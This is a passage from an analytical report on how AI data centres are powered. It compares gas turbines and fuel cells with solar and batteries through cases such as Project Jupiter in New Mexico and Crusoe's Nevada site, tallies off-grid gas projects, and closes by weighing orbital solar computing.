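The clearest example of gas causing delay is Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle and OpenAI near Santa Teresa in southern New Mexico, one of the sunniest parts of the country. It would have about 1.3 GW of computing equipment. Its developers first planned to power it with gas turbines and diesel generators, but in 2026 they switched to as much as 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which convert natural gas to electricity without burning it. Oracle (2026) presented the change to regulators as a lower-impact choice.

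The fuel cells still need gas, but the state's land commissioner refused in March 2026, and again in July, to let a pipeline cross a short stretch of state land, according to the New Mexico State Land Office's *New Mexico Land Commissioner Garcia Richard Again Denies Request*. They also need an air-quality permit. KANW's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that Oracle redesigned the plant in October to cut its yearly greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 to 5.7 million tons. That month the data centre buildings were nearly complete, but the only sign of the power plant was a truck carrying sample fuel cells, according to KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026).

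In November the developers and the state asked to cancel the December hearing on Project Jupiter's permit because regulators needed more time to study the redesign. The decision will probably fall to the next governor, Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause large data centres on her first day (KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, 2026).

Solar panels would have needed neither the pipeline nor an air permit, but they would have required far more equipment and land. Scaled up to 1.3 GW of computing equipment, the solar and battery design by Newkirk and colleagues needs about 11 GW of panels, 26 GWh of batteries and 180 square kilometres of land. The panels would equal almost a third of the large-scale solar capacity that American builders finished in 2025. The developers have promised 500 MW of renewables by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032, together enough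 for perhaps a sixth of the site's electricity.

### A megawatt of solar in Nevada

Crusoe also runs the main working example of AI computers powered by solar panels and batteries. The site in Sparks, Nevada, opened in June 2025 on the campus of Redwood Materials, a battery recycler. Solar panels and used electric-car batteries, with 12 MW of power and 63 MWh of storage, supply four small prefabricated data centres. Redwood Materials says the companies built the system in just under four months.

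The Nevada system was available 99.2% of the time over its first seven months, which implies about 40 hours of outages, and 99.9% of the time with the grid as backup, according to Crusoe (2026). The 99.2% figure is close to the 99% target in the simulations by Newkirk and colleagues. But Latitude Media calls the original site a one-megawatt proof of concept. At that load, the batteries could run the computers for about 63 hours, compared with about 16 hours in the simulated designs. The result therefore shows that a very large battery makes a small site reliable, but it is weaker evidence about designs that might be affordable at 1 GW.

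In March 2026 the companies announced that they would expand from four modules to 24, providing nearly seven times the computing on what Redwood's chief executive called the same energy infrastructure. If power use also rises sevenfold, the batteries will last about nine hours, less than a winter night, and the site will need the grid much more often unless the companies add storage.

### Horinger

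China has tried to move computing toward its wind and solar plants. Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, has a cloud data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, a region with some of the country's best wind and sunshine. A 2022 national plan made Horinger one of ten data centre clusters. In 2024 the government set a target for new data centres in these clusters to use more than 80% green electricity by the end of 2025.

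Buyers can count green certificates toward the 80% share, so it resembles the yearly matching that American companies do. Coal plants still generate most of Inner Mongolia's electricity, and a campus on the regional grid uses their power on calm nights. Horinger shows that a government can direct data centres to windy and sunny places, but an 80% share that can include certificates is not evidence that wind and solar run the computers.

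### Counting the self-powered sites

In July 2026, Occam Edge was tracking 12 American projects that rely mainly on their own power plants, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* publicized the count. It excludes sites with only emergency generators and includes some that also use the grid. Most of the 12 had not yet opened. The sites Occam Edge examines in detail, Colossus 2 near Memphis and two campuses at Abilene, use gas.

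Colossus 2 belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed his AI developer, xAI. Mississippi regulators approved 41 permanent turbines for it, with a total capacity of 1.24 GW. Occam Edge found that it was instead running on 60 rented, trailer-mounted turbines totaling 1.4 GW, under a state rule that exempts portable units for up to 12 months.

Wider counts give much larger totals. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid* counts every American data centre that planned its own power plant, and Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives later figures from Thomas's firm, Cleanview. Holbrook and colleagues count equipment orders. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's worldwide total.

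| Source | What it counts | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Occam Edge, July 2026 | 12 US sites that run mainly on their own power | 10.6 GW announced |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 59 US sites that plan their own power | 90 GW planned, 2 GW operating |
| Newsroom America, October 2026 | over 100 gas plants at US data centres | 115 GW planned, 15.8 GW under construction, 4.9 GW operating |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | binding equipment orders for on-site AI power | 75 GW |
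| EconoTimes, November 2026 | gas plants proposed beside data centres worldwide | 181 GW |

The operating figure more than doubled in a few months, so these plants are being built as well as announced, but they are still a small part of the total.

Cases like these are good evidence of what builders preferred under the prices and rules of 2024 to 2026, and each finished site proves that its design can work at that size. Nobody has tried and failed to run a 1 GW solar-and-battery site, so the absence of one does not prove that it is impossible. The success of a one-megawatt site in Nevada also does not show that developers could find panels, land and crews for dozens of sites a thousand times as large.

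### Why the largest sites use gas

Many developers avoid the backlog for gas turbines by buying other power equipment, which weakens one reason to choose solar. Only one of the 59 projects in Thomas's study plans to use the large turbines with the longest waits. The others chose truck-mounted turbines, jet engines adapted for power plants, fuel cells, or piston engines like those in ships. In Memphis in 2024, xAI used rented gas generators to go from site work to running computers in about four months. GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35 MW mobile turbines in 14 days.

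Small gas units also suit most of these developers' plan to run on their own power first and connect to the grid later. Meta, for example, plans to run 813 small gas generators off the grid at its El Paso site for five years, after which the local utility may connect them to its network. Once a data centre has a grid connection, its generators can serve as backup, replacing the diesel units it would otherwise buy. Solar panels would then lower the electricity bill but could not provide backup.

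Gas has a smaller reliability advantage than one might expect. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid gas projects that plan for only two or three nines of uptime (99% or 99.9%), and the Nevada solar site achieved two. In July 2026 a fault shut down the turbines at a smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia for 24 hours, and the site ran on diesel while air quality was poor. Gas turbines also lose power in hot weather. Occam Edge estimates that some types would deliver about a quarter less than their rated power on a 45 °C afternoon, when cooling demand peaks.

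If 3–5% of a fleet of 41 fuel-burning turbines is out of order at any time, a few spares can cover the one or two missing units. Spare solar panels help only partly, because a cloudy week cuts the output of all the panels at once. A developer can combine the two sources, as the Agnew gold mine in Australia does. Its off-grid system gets half of its energy from renewables and the rest from fuel-burning generators, and its operator reports 99.99% reliability. Google's Meitner project takes much the same approach to powering AI.

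Cost is a weaker explanation for choosing gas. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) finds that an efficient gas plant beats solar with batteries as an on-site supply, and the simulations agree when they ignore the cost of waiting. Holbrook and colleagues put an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, compared with roughly $11 billion for solar and batteries at Newkirk and colleagues' prices. But Thomas estimates that a gigawatt of AI data centre earns $10–12 billion a year, so a solar site could earn back the extra $6 billion by opening more than six months earlier. Developers who choose gas evidently don't expect solar to make up the difference.

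Limited land explains some choices of gas over solar. Meta's gas plants in New Albany, Ohio, are in a business park, where a solar farm for the same load would not fit. Land is a weaker explanation in Texas, New Mexico and Wyoming, where it is plentiful, but a developer there would still have to assemble more than 100 square kilometres for each gigawatt, probably from many owners.

Developers have been willing to buy untried equipment, so habit doesn't explain their choice of power sources well. Crusoe ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant. Lenders are more cautious. They want a long-term contract with a dependable customer and a credible schedule before they pay for equipment. Gas suppliers such as VoltaGrid now offer complete power supplies under long contracts with guaranteed uptime, but no solar company has yet sold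 a comparable service at 1 GW.

Policy has favoured gas in several states. Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site power plants, with no public hearing. New Mexico exempted operators of private power networks from its renewable energy requirements. The early end of federal tax credits for solar and wind also favours gas.

That advantage may be shrinking. Besides Project Jupiter, a Microsoft supplier in New Jersey has struggled to get an air permit for its 400 MW gas plant. But Texas approved a 2.6 GW gas plant for another OpenAI campus in November 2026, bringing permitted on-site gas capacity for data centres there to about 26 GW (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause further permits. She would probably pause solar-powered data centres too, so tighter rules on building data centres would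 not necessarily help solar, though tighter rules on air pollution would.

The best explanation for choosing gas is that developers could get the equipment, start running it quickly, and later keep it as backup. Both reasons would be weaker if gas permits took two years and a solar site opened on time.

### Solar-powered computers in orbit

Some companies want to put the computers in space to avoid night, clouds and objections from neighbours. A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, and sunlight there is about 36% stronger than the standard used to rate panels on the ground. A panel in such an orbit would produce about eight times as much energy as one on the ground with the global average capacity factor of 16%, and would need far less battery storage.

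Tests of AI computing in orbit have been very small so far. In November 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip, which it used to run and train small AI models. That month Google described Project Suncatcher, a design for groups of satellites that would carry Google's own AI chips and exchange data by laser. Its engineers had exposed a chip to a proton beam to imitate radiation in space and tested the laser link on the ground. Google planned to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027 with the satellite company Planet. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres.

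Computers on a satellite are hard to cool because there is no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, so the satellite can only radiate it. An ideal two-sided radiator at 60 °C sheds about 1.4 kW per square metre, so 1 GW of computers would need about 0.7 square kilometres of radiators as well as more than 3 square kilometres of solar panels. Technicians also can't replace a failed chip in orbit.

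Whether orbital computing is practical depends on launch costs. Google estimated that its cost could compete with the energy costs of data centres on the ground if launch prices fell below about $200 per kilogram, which it said might happen by the mid-2030s. On that schedule, orbital sites could add little AI computing within the next ten years.
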